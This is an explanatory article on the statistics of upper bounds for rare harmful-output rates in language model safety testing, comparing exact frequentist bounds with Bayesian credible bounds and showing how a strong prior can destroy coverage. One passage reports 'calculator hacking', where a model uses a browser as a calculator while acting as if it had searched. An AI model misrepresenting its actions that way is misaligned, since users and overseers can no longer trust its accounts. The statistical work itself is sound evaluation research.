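# Frequentist coverage of Bayesian upper bounds on rare harmful-output rates

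## The harm rate, the test sample and what an upper bound promises

A language model generates text by random sampling, so the same request can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Before releasing a model, developers send it test requests and count the harmful answers. Even when the count is zero or close to it, they need to state how often harm could occur in use. They usually do this with an upper bound, a figure that the true rate does not exceed, at a stated level such as 95%.

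There are two main ways to compute an upper bound. A frequentist bound uses only the test results. A Bayesian bound combines them with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates that the developer fixes before seeing the results. Both kinds can be labeled "95%", but the percentage means something different in each case. If the developer chooses the prior badly, a 95% Bayesian bound can be false much more often than one time in twenty. A bound's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it is true. Coverage matters most to readers who do not share the developer's beliefs, such as a regulator or a customer.

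### Tests, judges and the harm rate

A test consists of a prompt, one output the model generates in reply, and a judge's verdict on that output. The judge returns 1 if the output is harmful and 0 otherwise. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, allow the judge to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The harm rate θ is the probability that one test, drawn from a stated source of prompts and outputs, yields a harmful output.

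The definition of θ has to include the source, because θ changes with it. Nazeri and colleagues fix a single prompt, so all the randomness comes from the model's sampling. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also draw the prompts at random and give each prompt its own probability of eliciting harm, so the harm rate for the whole source is the average of those probabilities. Even how the outputs are sampled makes a large difference. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave one answer per request and always picked the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When the researchers kept the same model, requests and judge but drew 10,000 random answers to each request,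 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes that a harm rate is a property of the model together with the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat considered and the sampling plan, rather than of the model alone. For example, a stricter judge that flags borderline answers raises θ even though the model hasn't changed. An upper bound published without these details therefore has no definite meaning.

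Suppose now that a developer runs n tests, that each has the same probability θ of a harmful verdict, and that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not alter the probabilities for the others. The number of harmful outputs, X, then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] θ^x (1 − θ)^(n − x)

The fraction in front counts the ways to place x harmful outputs among n tests, and the rest is the probability of any one such arrangement. These conditions hold by design if a developer picks every prompt at random from the source and generates one fresh output for each. Many real test sets don't meet them, because their prompts often share templates and because judges make mistakes.

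The running example from here on is the simplest case of interest: 1,000 independent tests, no harmful output, and a stated level of 95%.

### Why a count of zero calls for an upper bound

The natural estimate of θ is the observed share, x/n. In the running example it is zero, which, taken literally, would mean that the model cannot produce a harmful output. The same problem arises in other fields. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, repeat some examples from Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), including a surgeon whose record is still perfect and an airline that has never had a fatality. Each record is evidence that the probability is low, but does not establish how low.

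Under the binomial model, if the true harm rate were 1%, a sample of 1,000 tests would be clean, with no harmful outputs, only about once in 23,000 attempts. *SignalCount* (2026) gives this figure for the same problem in database searches. At a true rate of 0.1% the chance of a clean sample is 37%, and at 0.01% it is 90%. A clean sample is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 1% but does little to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%.

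That choice matters because people use these models at such large scale. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. Over a million requests like those in the test, a rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 harmful outputs and a rate of 0.01% about 100. Angell and colleagues calculate that even a rate of one in a million produces an average of one harmful output a day for every million daily requests. An estimate of zero gives no indication of these possibilities, but an upper bound shows how high the rate could plausibly be.

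The interval that most introductory textbooks teach fails when the sample contains no harmful outputs. It is the observed share, x/n, plus or minus a margin proportional to the square root of (x/n)(1 − x/n)/n. When x = 0, the margin is zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero and wrongly implies that the rate is exactly zero. If the true rate is 0.1%, this will happen in 37% of samples of 1,000.

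### The exact bound and the rule of three

A better bound comes from asking which rates would make a clean sample a surprise. The probability that a single test is harmless is 1 − θ, so the probability that n independent tests are all harmless is (1 − θ)^n. This probability shrinks as θ grows. Let α be the risk of error that the developer accepts, which is 0.05 for a 95% level. The bound is the rate at which the probability of a clean sample has fallen to exactly α:

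(1 − θ)^n = α, which gives θ = 1 − α^(1/n)

For the running example, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.299%. Any higher rate would have produced a clean sample less than 5% of the time.

Taking logarithms of the formula gives n ln(1 − θ) = ln α. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is very close to −θ, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so θ is close to 2.996/n. Rounding up gives 3/n, the "rule of three", or 0.3% in the running example. This is slightly larger than the exact bound, so it is conservative. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to apply the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. Other levels change only the numerator. *SignalCount* works at 90% and uses 2.303/n.

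Published bounds for the same data can differ because some authors compute a two-sided interval. They divide the 5% risk equally between the two ends and replace α by α/2, as Nazeri and colleagues do. For 1,000 clean tests, this gives an upper bound of 0.368%, while the one-sided formula gives 0.299%. The one-sided form is the natural choice when the only question is how high the rate could be.

The formula for a clean sample is a special case of the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound. For an observed count x, the bound is the harm rate at which a sample would contain x or fewer harmful outputs with probability α. One harmful output in 1,000 tests gives a bound of about 0.47%, and the bound rises with the count. Statisticians call this bound "exact" in a technical sense that depends on coverage.

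If we drew the whole sample repeatedly at a fixed true rate θ, each sample would give a count, and each count would give a bound. Coverage is the share of samples in which the bound is at or above θ. It can fall well short of the nominal level, which is the percentage stated with the bound. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that the textbook interval with a nominal level of 95% has a coverage of only 79.2% when the true rate is 0.5% and the sample size is 592.

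A bound is exact, in the sense used by Thulin (2013) in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, if its coverage is at least the nominal level at every θ. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound meets this standard by construction. It falls below the true rate only when the observed count is so low that, at the true rate, a count that low or lower has probability less than α. Together, such counts occur in less than a fraction α of samples.

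With 1,000 tests, the exact bound can never be lower than 0.299%, its value when no test produces a harmful output. So whenever the true rate is 0.299% or less, the bound holds in every sample and its coverage is 100%. If a model's harm rate is near 0.01%, the exact bound is reliable but about thirty times too high. Thulin notes that some regulators insist on exact methods, which are considered too cautious in much of the statistical literature.

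### Two meanings of 95%

The exact bound is a confidence bound, so its percentage describes how often the method gives true statements over repeated samples. A credible upper bound comes instead from the posterior, the updated distribution over θ. To get the posterior, the developer multiplies the prior weight of each possible rate by the probability of the observed results at that rate, which is (1 − θ)^n for a clean sample, and then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The 95% credible upper bound is the value that θ falls below with 95% posterior probability.

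A case with only two possible rates shows how the two percentages can differ. With so few possible values, the credible bound is the lowest rate that θ is at or below with at least 95% probability. Suppose that of every 10,000 models, 9,500 have a harm rate of 0.01% and 500 have a harm rate of 0.1%. A developer knows these shares, uses them as the prior and runs 1,000 tests on each model. About 8,596 of the safer models and 184 of the others produce no harmful output. After such a result, the posterior probability of the lower rate is 8,596 out of 8,780, or 97.9%, and the developer reports a credible upper bound of 0.01%. If the tests instead produce one harmful output, that probability is only 82%, and the reported bound rises to 0.1%.

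About 2% of all reports of 0.01% are false, well within the 5% that the label allows. But if a developer repeatedly tests one of the 500 riskier models, 37% of the samples come out clean, and each clean sample leads the developer to report a bound ten times too low. The coverage of this "95%" bound is therefore 63% at a true rate of 0.1%, compared with 100% at a true rate of 0.01%. Weighting these figures by the shares of the models gives an average coverage of 98%.

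Both calculations are correct. The credible bound is reliable across a population of models that matches the prior, but it can be unreliable for a particular kind of model within that population. Its reliability also depends on the share of each kind. If half of the models had the higher rate and the developer kept using the old prior, 29% of the reports of 0.01% would be false. The exact bound of 0.299% would be true for every clean model under either set of shares, but it would be the same for both kinds.

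Readers often mistake a confidence bound for a credible bound. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals, on whether the stated percentage is the probability that an already computed interval contains the true value. He answered "obviously in the negative". The paper also gives an extreme example, a method that takes two measurements of a quantity and reports an interval containing every number if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. The method is right half the time, yet anyone who looks at the interval knows whether it is right. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* finds such misreadings in every population investigated, including people with long experience.

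So an upper bound of 0.299% does not mean that the model in hand has a 95% chance of a harm rate below 0.299%, because that claim would require a prior. Many readers of safety reports want such a claim, which is a fair argument for the Bayesian approach. The argument for coverage is that outsiders can rely on it without first agreeing with the developer about which rates are likely.

### How many clean tests a low bound needs

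Solving the formula for n gives the number of tests that must all be free of harmful outputs for the exact 95% bound to fall to a chosen rate θ: n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − θ), rounded up. Kaur lists the results for rates down to 0.001%, and the last row follows from the same formula.

| Upper bound to support | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |
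| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 2,995,731 |

Reducing the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests, which is efficient by statistical standards. As *First time seeing a rare event* points out, the interval after a clean sample narrows in proportion to 1/n, whereas an interval around a moderate mix of outcomes narrows only in proportion to 1/√n. The number of tests required is still far larger than is common in practice. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur audited has 2,100 prompts, and a clean run on it supports a bound of 0.14%. A clean run on AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, supports a bound of 0.57%.

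Supporting a bound is harder than the table suggests, because the tests must produce no harmful outputs. If a developer hopes to support a bound of 0.1%, a model with a true rate of 0.05%, half that bound, has only a 22% chance of producing no harmful outputs in 2,995 tests. At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. For the chance to reach 95%, the true rate must be nearly sixty times lower than the bound.

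A prior can reduce the upper bound without more tests. Developers usually have some relevant knowledge before testing, such as results from earlier versions of the model or from similar models given the same safety training. Winkler and colleagues illustrate the effect with a medical example in which radiologists gave a new contrast agent to 167 patients and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The old agent had caused reactions in about 0.15% of patients. A prior centred on that figure, with a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%, reduced the bound to 0.11%. Without the prior, reaching that bound would take about 2,700 patients with no serious reactions.

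In the running example, the developer's prior has a mean of 0.01% and carries as much weight as about 10,000 earlier tests, ten times the number the developer actually ran.

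## How a developer's prior sets the upper bound

A prior for a harm rate has to spread its weight over the numbers between 0 and 1. Statisticians usually take it from the beta family, whose members have two parameters, a and b, and a density at θ proportional to

θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1)

A Beta(a, b) prior has mean a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which gives every rate the same weight. The developer's prior in the running example, Beta(1, 9,999), has its highest density at zero and falls steeply as the rate increases.

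### Updating a beta prior

Suppose n tests produce x harmful outputs. The probability of that result is proportional to θ^x (1 − θ)^(n − x). Multiplying it by the prior density only changes the exponents:

θ^(a + x − 1) (1 − θ)^(b + n − x − 1)

This is again a beta density, so the posterior is Beta(a + x, b + n − x). Each harmful output adds 1 to a and each harmless one adds 1 to b, so statisticians often interpret a and b as counts of harmful and harmless outputs in earlier tests. Under that interpretation, the developer's prior is equivalent to 10,000 earlier tests with one harmful output, even if nobody ran them. The uniform prior is equivalent to two earlier tests with one harmful output, although people choose it to express no knowledge.

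The 95% credible upper bound is the 95% quantile of this posterior. Most cases need software, but a clean sample and a prior with a = 1 give a short formula:

1 − 0.05^(1/(b + n)), or about 3/(b + n)

This is the rule of three with b added to the number of tests. For the developer's prior it gives 3/10,999, or 0.027%. Running about 11,000 more clean tests would halve that figure, and so would adding 11,000 to b before testing starts.

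Thulin writes the exact bound as a quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x), the distribution the update would return if a were 1 and b were 0. Using the exact bound is therefore like adding one harmful test and no harmless ones to the record.

### The same tests under different priors

The table gives the 95% upper bound before any tests, after the clean sample of the running example, and after a sample of 1,000 with three harmful outputs.

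| Prior | No tests yet | 0 harmful in 1,000 | 3 harmful in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 95% | 0.299% | 0.77% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 99.4% | 0.192% | 0.70% |
| Developer's, Beta(1, 9,999) | 0.030% | 0.027% | 0.07% |
| None (exact bound) | – | 0.299% | 0.77% |

The uniform prior's bound and the exact bound agree to the precision shown, because their calculations differ by only one harmless test in a thousand. The Jeffreys prior, the standard matching prior for a proportion, counts as half a harmful test, while the uniform prior counts as a whole one, so the Jeffreys bound after a clean sample is about a third lower. The difference nearly disappears once the sample contains a few harmful outputs.

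After 1,000 tests with no harmful outputs, the developer's 95% upper bound is 0.027%, about one-eleventh of the exact bound. Almost all of that difference comes from the prior, which puts the bound at 0.030% before any tests are run. A reader who sees only the test results and the final bound could easily suppose that the bound is low mainly because of the tests.

When 1,000 tests produce three harmful outputs, the observed rate is 0.3%, but the developer's upper bound is 0.07%, less than a quarter of that rate. The bound is so low because the prior is equivalent to one harmful output in 10,000 earlier tests, and adding the real results gives four in 11,000. Under this prior, the chance of three or more harmful outputs in 1,000 tests is about one in 1,300. Such a result is strong evidence that the prior is wrong, but the Bayesian update doesn't require anyone to reconsider the prior as a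 whole.

The sum a + b suggests how much a prior weighs, but it is a poor guide to how far the prior lowers the bound after a clean sample. Consider three priors with the same mean, 0.01%:

- Beta(1, 9,999) counts for 10,000 tests and gives a bound of 0.027%.
- Beta(0.1, 999.9) counts for 1,000 tests and gives 0.029%.
- Beta(0.01, 99.99) counts for only 100 tests and gives 0.0003%.

The lightest of these priors produces by far the lowest bound. It puts about 92% of its weight on rates below one in a million. The rest is spread over much higher rates, which bring the mean up to its set value, but a clean sample rules out most of them. The bound is also fragile, since a single harmful output in the 1,000 tests would raise it from 0.0003% to about 0.27%.

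### Where a developer's prior could come from

The most obvious source for the prior is the previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often successive OpenAI models misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations, using a language model as the judge. We can use its figures to check how well one model's harm rate predicts the next model's. They cover nine kinds of disallowed content across three model changes (GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then to GPT-5.2, then to GPT-5.4), which gives 27 comparisons.

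The median change in the rate was a factor of about 1.5, up or down. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, self-harm content fell only slightly, from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 model replies, but hate content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 and extremist content from 0.1 to 2.0. The rate at least doubled in six of the 27 cases and more than tripled in four of those.

Any Beta(1, b) prior with a low mean has a 95% upper bound of about three times that mean, so a developer who sets the mean at the previous model's rate assigns a 5% chance to the rate more than tripling. In OpenAI's data, the rate more than tripled in 15% of cases. The comparison is rough, because the categories are related and extremist content is so rare that some of the change in its rate must be noise. It still suggests that a prior of this shape is somewhat too confident, even when the developer has measured the earlier rate well.

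Counting the earlier data at full weight would be much worse. Suppose a developer treated 100,000 GPT-5 replies as tests of GPT-5.1. For hate content, the prior would be Beta(11.4, 99,988.6), with a 95% bound of about 17 per 100,000. The actual rate for GPT-5.1 was more than twice that, and another 1,000 tests would hardly have moved the bound. A large sample from the old model gives a precise estimate of its rate but little information about how much the new model's rate differs. Williams and colleagues also found that rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between models, so an earlier rate depends on the weeks in which the developer measured it.

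Internal tests of the new model are another possible source. The OpenAI researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies as a forecast. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate later seen in use. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, some of which they have since fixed.

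In 11 of 20 categories, the simulation forecast GPT-5.4's behavior better than the assumption that it would behave like its predecessor, but the simulation's average score was no better. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation gave the better forecast in 8. An earlier rate is therefore a reasonable center for a prior, but a poor guide to the changes that matter most.

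Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, are more optimistic about borrowing from older models. They suggest using an older version's results as the prior for a newer one, or a base model's results as the prior for its fine-tuned version. In their simulation, this ranked models more accurately from a small number of new trials. But they created each "updated" model by shifting the parameters of the original's beta distribution by one unit, so the old results were relevant by construction. The simulation also concerned accuracy on questions, where success is common, and did not test upper bounds.

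A developer can also rely on expert judgment. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) defend this in *HiBayES*, which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They argue that evaluators usually know something from models of the same family or from similar tests, and that a prior states that knowledge where others can criticize it. They prefer mildly informative priors, which data can overturn, and recommend a prior predictive check, in which evaluators work out what results the prior leads them to expect before looking at the actual results. For the developer's prior, the check gives a 91% chance of a clean sample and a 1 in 1,300 chance of three or more harmful outputs. A developer who would not be very surprised by three harmful outputs should not use that prior.

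People can openly criticize a prior only if it is published, and no AI laboratory appears to have published an informative prior for a harm rate or an upper bound computed from one. The OpenAI study comes closest, but it uses the previous model's rate as a single forecast, with no distribution around it. The only prior in its calculation is the Jeffreys prior, which turns K harmful replies out of N into an estimated rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1) so that no forecast is exactly zero. The developer's prior in the running example is therefore hypothetical. It shows what the method permits, but nobody yet knows how strong real developers' priors would be.

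### What published Bayesian evaluations use

Published Bayesian evaluations of language models mostly use weak, general-purpose priors. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, extend a 2025 workshop paper by Longjohn and colleagues. In one test, they gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. For the main analysis, they sampled up to 50 outputs per request and recorded whether the model refused. They gave each request its own refusal probability with its own Beta(½, ½) prior, which puts most weight near 0 and 1, because they expected the model either to refuse a given request nearly always or to answer it nearly always.

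The repeated outputs revealed failures that one output per request would miss or misjudge. A single run, in which the model always picked the most likely next word, made the model look more reliable than it was. The posterior probability was 0.9 that the model refused at least one of the requests less than 2% of the time, and so gave a harmful answer to that request on almost every attempt.

Even these weak priors had a large effect when there were few outputs. Kher and colleagues repeated the analysis with five symmetric priors, from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1), to estimate how many of the 100 requests had a refusal rate above 95%. After five outputs per request, the average error of that estimate differed by about 60 requests between the best and worst priors. If the model has refused a request five times out of five, the probability that its refusal rate is above 95% is 26% under the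 uniform prior but 89% under Beta(0.1, 0.1). This can lead to very different estimates because the model always refuses most of the 100 requests.

HiBayES takes a different approach and connects the rates through a shared prior. It works with the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, positive or negative. In the simplest version, each domain of tasks, such as coding or reasoning, has its own log-odds, drawn from a normal distribution common to all domains. The center and spread of that distribution are themselves unknown and have priors of their own:

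- The overall mean has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- The spreads have half-normal priors, the positive half of a bell curve, with scales of 0.5 for the overall level and 0.1 for differences between domains.

Statisticians call such a model hierarchical. The results in each domain help estimate the common distribution, and the estimates for the other domains move toward that distribution, most strongly in domains with little data.

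A second version deals with tasks that a model tends to pass or fail every time. Each task has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p and concentration φ. When φ is large, the tasks have similar rates, and when it is small, most rates lie near 0 or 1. The prior for φ is a gamma distribution with mean 10.

Luettgau and colleagues designed these priors for tests of ability. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 47% of coding tasks and 84% of reasoning tasks. A standard normal prior on the log-odds suits such results because it puts 95% of its weight on rates between 12% and 88%. It does not suit rare harms, because a harm rate of 0.1% has log-odds of −6.9, almost seven standard deviations from the center of the prior. Used alone in the running example, this prior would give an upper bound of about 0.9%, three times the exact bound. A prior that is mild for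 ability tests can therefore be very strong for rare harms, and here it makes the model look more dangerous than the test results alone would.

### The hidden prior on an average

Separate priors that are weak for each prompt can be very strong for the average of the prompts' harm rates, which is the rate a developer usually wants to report for the whole set. They can be this strong although using a separate prior for every prompt looks even more cautious, since it assumes nothing about how the prompts are related.

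If a developer places independent uniform priors on the harm rates of 100 prompts, each rate could be anything from 0 to 100% before testing. But high and low rates largely cancel in the average, so the priors imply a 95% probability that the average rate is between 44% and 56%. The developer never chose that belief and would probably reject it.

Now suppose the model produces 10 outputs for each prompt and all 1,000 are harmless. Each prompt's posterior is Beta(1, 11), with a mean of 1/12, or 8.3%. The posterior for the average rate lies between about 7% and 10%, with a 95% upper bound of 9.6%. It makes a harmful-output rate of at least 6% nearly certain, although no harmful output was observed. The exact bound for 1,000 harmless outputs is 0.299%, and it remains valid even if the rate varies between prompts, because unequal rates with the same average only make an all-harmless sample less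 likely.

The result follows from treating a and b as counts of earlier tests. Each uniform prior adds one harmful and one harmless test, so 100 priors add 100 of each. The total is then 100 harmful outputs in 1,200 tests, or 8.3%. Because the priors are independent, clean results on 99 prompts don't change the estimate for the hundredth.

Spreading the same number of tests over more prompts increases the prior's effect. With 1,000 prompts and one clean output each, the posterior for the average rate centers on 33%. Jeffreys priors reduce this effect but don't remove it. For 100 prompts, they add the equivalent of 50 harmful tests, which puts the average near 4.5% and the upper bound at 5.6%. In the JailbreakBench analysis, they would put the model's average rate of failing to refuse at about 1% even if it had refused each of the 100 requests all 50 times.

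The hidden prior on the average can also lower the upper bound. Under Beta(0.001, 1), each prompt has a 98% probability of a harm rate below one in a billion. Together, a hundred such priors add the equivalent of only a tenth of a harmful output. After the same 1,000 clean outputs, the upper bound on the average is about 0.05%, six times lower than the exact bound and nearly 200 times lower than the bound from uniform priors. A developer could defend Beta(0.001, 1) by saying that most prompts are safe, or uniform priors by saying that nothing is known about the prompts, without mentioning the average, where the two choices differ so much.

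Kher and colleagues list the assumption that prompts are independent among their method's main limitations and suggest a hierarchical model as future work. The beta version of HiBayES has the right structure because all the prompts share a mean p, so clean results on some of them lower the expected rate for the rest. The developer would still need to replace the standard normal prior for p with one that gives real weight to rates of 0.1% and below. The choice of prior can move the bound as much as any in the table above, but this prior is on the reported rate itself, so a reader can see what the developer has assumed about that rate.

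## How often the bound fails when the prior is wrong

A reader who knows the developer's prior can calculate how often the resulting bound would be true at any given harm rate, without running more tests or judging whether the prior is reasonable. For the prior in the running example, the 95% bound is always true if the harm rate is 0.01% and almost never true if it is 0.1%.

### The coverage function

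Once the developer has fixed the prior and the number of tests, each count x of harmful outputs leads to one bound, U(x). The bound is true when U(x) is at least θ, so coverage at θ is the total probability of the counts for which that happens:

C(θ) = Σ 1{U(x) ≥ θ} · Bin(x; n, θ)

The sum runs over every x from 0 to n. The term 1{U(x) ≥ θ} equals 1 if the bound holds and 0 otherwise, and Bin(x; n, θ) is the binomial probability of x harmful outputs.

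Under the developer's prior, x harmful outputs in 1,000 tests give the posterior Beta(1 + x, 10,999 − x). Its 95% quantiles are the bounds:

| Harmful outputs in 1,000 tests | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 0.027% | 0.043% | 0.057% | 0.070% | 0.083% | 0.096% | 0.108% |

Suppose the true rate is 0.05%. Only the bounds for zero and one harmful output are below this rate, so coverage is the probability of two or more harmful outputs. The probability of none is 0.9995^1000, or 0.6065, and the probability of exactly one is 1,000 × 0.0005 × 0.9995^999, or 0.3034. Coverage is therefore 1 − 0.6065 − 0.3034, or about 9%, which means the "95%" bound is too low in about 91% of samples.

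The same steps give the coverage at other rates:

| True harm rate | Prior probability of a rate at least this high | Fewest harmful outputs that make the bound true | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 37% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.03% | 5% | 1 | 26% |
| 0.05% | 0.7% | 2 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 6 | 0.06% |

At a true rate of 0.1%, 1,000 tests produce one harmful output on average, but the Bayesian bound reaches 0.1% only if they produce at least six. The exact bound is at or above the true rate in every sample, for all four rates.

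Coverage is 100% for every rate up to 0.0272%, the bound that a clean sample gives. Just above that rate, the bound from a clean sample is too low, and 76% of samples are clean, so coverage falls to 24%. It then climbs to 35% as the rate rises, because fewer samples are clean. Just above 0.0431%, the bound from a sample with one harmful output is also too low, and coverage drops to 7%.

Particle physicists see this pattern when they search for rare processes, where they also count a few events and report an upper limit. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004), in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, computed the coverage of 90% Bayesian limits on such a process. In their simplest case, with a flat prior, one observed event gives a limit of 3.8897, and coverage drops sharply as the true value passes that number. They point out that when data come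 in whole counts, the coverage of most methods varies with the true value. A method whose coverage never falls below the nominal level must therefore exceed it at some values.

In that simplest case, the flat prior kept coverage at or above 90% at every true value. Heinrich and colleagues then added an expected background of three events and a 10% uncertainty in the detector's efficiency. In the range they plotted, coverage stayed above 90% with the flat prior but fell to about 87% with a prior proportional to 1/√s, where s is the unknown rate. A prior proportional to 1/s puts so much weight near zero that the upper limit was always zero, so the bound failed for every positive rate.

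The developer's bound also has zero coverage when the true harm rate is above about 9.6%, because the prior limits the bound to that value even if all 1,000 outputs are harmful.

### How many tests overcome the prior

More tests reduce the prior's influence, but slowly. If the true rate is 0.1% and the developer keeps the same prior, coverage rises with the number of tests as follows:

| Tests | Expected harmful outputs | Coverage of the developer's 95% bound |
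|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 77% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 91% |

At a true rate of 0.1%, 10,000 tests would produce about ten harmful outputs. The prior is equivalent to 10,000 earlier tests with only one, so it makes the total about nine too low. The bound's safety margin allows for random variation in the count, so the shortfall matters less as that variation grows. With 100,000 tests, the count typically varies by about 10 in either direction, and a shortfall of nine uses up much of the margin. With a million tests, the count varies by about 32, and the same shortfall uses up much less of it. Coverage would reach 94% at about 12 million tests.

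A smaller error in the prior is easier to correct. When the true rate is 0.03%, the prior is short by only two harmful outputs, and coverage reaches 80% after 10,000 tests.

Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2017), in *Bayesian posteriors for arbitrarily rare events*, asked which priors the data can correct when the true probability θ may be extremely small. Their main condition is that the prior density behaves like a power of θ as θ approaches zero. The density must also be positive and continuous between 0 and 1 and satisfy a similar condition near 1. For any such prior and any tolerance ε, they prove that there is a number N such that, whenever nθ is at least N, the posterior mean after n observations is within a fraction ε of θ with probability at least 1 − ε.

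Under the theorem, a developer needs a sample large enough that the expected number of harmful outputs, nθ, reaches N, however rare those outputs are. N depends on the prior and the tolerance ε but not on θ. For the uniform prior, N = 2/ε³ is sufficient, or 2,000 expected harmful outputs at a 10% tolerance. Fudenberg and colleagues also show that no weaker condition on the sample size is sufficient.

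Every beta prior meets their condition, including the developer's, so enough data will correct it. But N grows with the prior's total weight, a + b. One of their examples has a Beta(j, 1) prior, a true probability of 1/12 and 4j trials. The posterior mean is at least twice the true probability in every possible sample, however large j is.

The theorem also concerns the posterior mean, and an accurate mean does not guarantee an accurate bound. After 100,000 tests at a true rate of 0.1%, the developer's posterior mean is only about 8% too low on average, but the bound is false in 23% of samples. By then the bound is so close to the mean that even a small error in the mean can put the bound below the true rate.

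Fudenberg and colleagues give an example of a prior that breaks their condition, with a density proportional to e^(−1/θ). This density vanishes so fast near zero that the number of tests needed grows with 1/θ² instead of 1/θ. A developer who used it would overstate a low harm rate, which is the safer error for an upper bound. Giving no weight to high rates also breaks the condition, and is more dangerous. If a developer spreads the prior evenly between 0 and 0.05%, no number of harmful outputs can raise the bound above 0.05%.

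Even a prior that the data can easily correct may give low coverage. Beta(0.01, 99.99) is the lightest of the earlier priors with a mean of 0.01%. A single harmful output raises its bound well above 0.1%, so at a true rate of 0.1% its coverage is 63%, compared with 0.06% for the developer's prior. But at a true rate of 0.01%, 90% of samples contain no harmful output, and each of these gives a bound of 0.0003%, which is below the true rate. Coverage there is about 10%, even though the prior's mean equals the true rate.

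### Why coverage averaged over the prior is always 95%

Despite these failures, the bound's coverage is exactly 95% when averaged over the prior used to compute it, for every continuous prior. Heinrich and colleagues give a full, short proof.

Let π(θ) be the prior density, π(θ | x) the posterior density after x harmful outputs, and m(x) the overall probability of x harmful outputs when θ comes from the prior. Bayes' theorem says that Bin(x; n, θ) π(θ) = m(x) π(θ | x), because both sides describe the chance of getting that rate and that count together. To average the coverage, we multiply C(θ) by π(θ) and integrate:

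∫ C(θ) π(θ) dθ = Σ ∫ 1{θ ≤ U(x)} Bin(x; n, θ) π(θ) dθ

For each count, the indicator limits the integral to rates from 0 to U(x). Replacing the product with m(x) π(θ | x) gives

Σ m(x) ∫₀^U(x) π(θ | x) dθ = Σ m(x) · 0.95 = 0.95

The inner integral is 0.95 because the developer chose U(x) as the value with 95% of the posterior below it. The probabilities m(x) add up to one, which completes the proof. In the earlier example with only two possible rates, the average was 98% because no bound could have exactly 95% of the posterior at or below it.

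The developer's prior puts 93.4% of its weight on rates below 0.0272%, where the bound always holds. Over the other 6.6%, average coverage is 24%. Coverage averaged over the whole prior is therefore 0.934 + 0.066 × 0.24, or 95%. The theorem can hold even if the bound fails most of the time at every rate the developer thought unlikely.

Average coverage also depends on the developer being right about how harm rates vary between models. If the real distribution has the same shape as the prior but twice the mean, 0.02%, average coverage is 79%. If the real mean is 0.03%, average coverage is 65%.

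Heinrich and colleagues call the theorem "of academic rather than practical interest", especially for a flat prior. A flat prior over all positive rates gives nearly all its weight to very high rates, while physicists care about coverage at low ones. They also describe an argument for accepting some kind of average coverage. The dips in coverage occur at different true values in different experiments, because they depend on details such as the detector's efficiency, so they could average out over many experiments that measure the same quantity. They add that most frequentist physicists do not accept this argument.

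The argument is reasonable when coverage dips slightly below the nominal level at scattered points, but it does not justify the developer's bound. Changing the number of tests moves the jumps in coverage, but at a true rate of 0.05%, coverage is still only about 3% with 500 tests, 9% with 1,000 and 26% with 2,000. At that rate, most bounds published from tests of these sizes would be false.

### Why simulations can miss a bad prior

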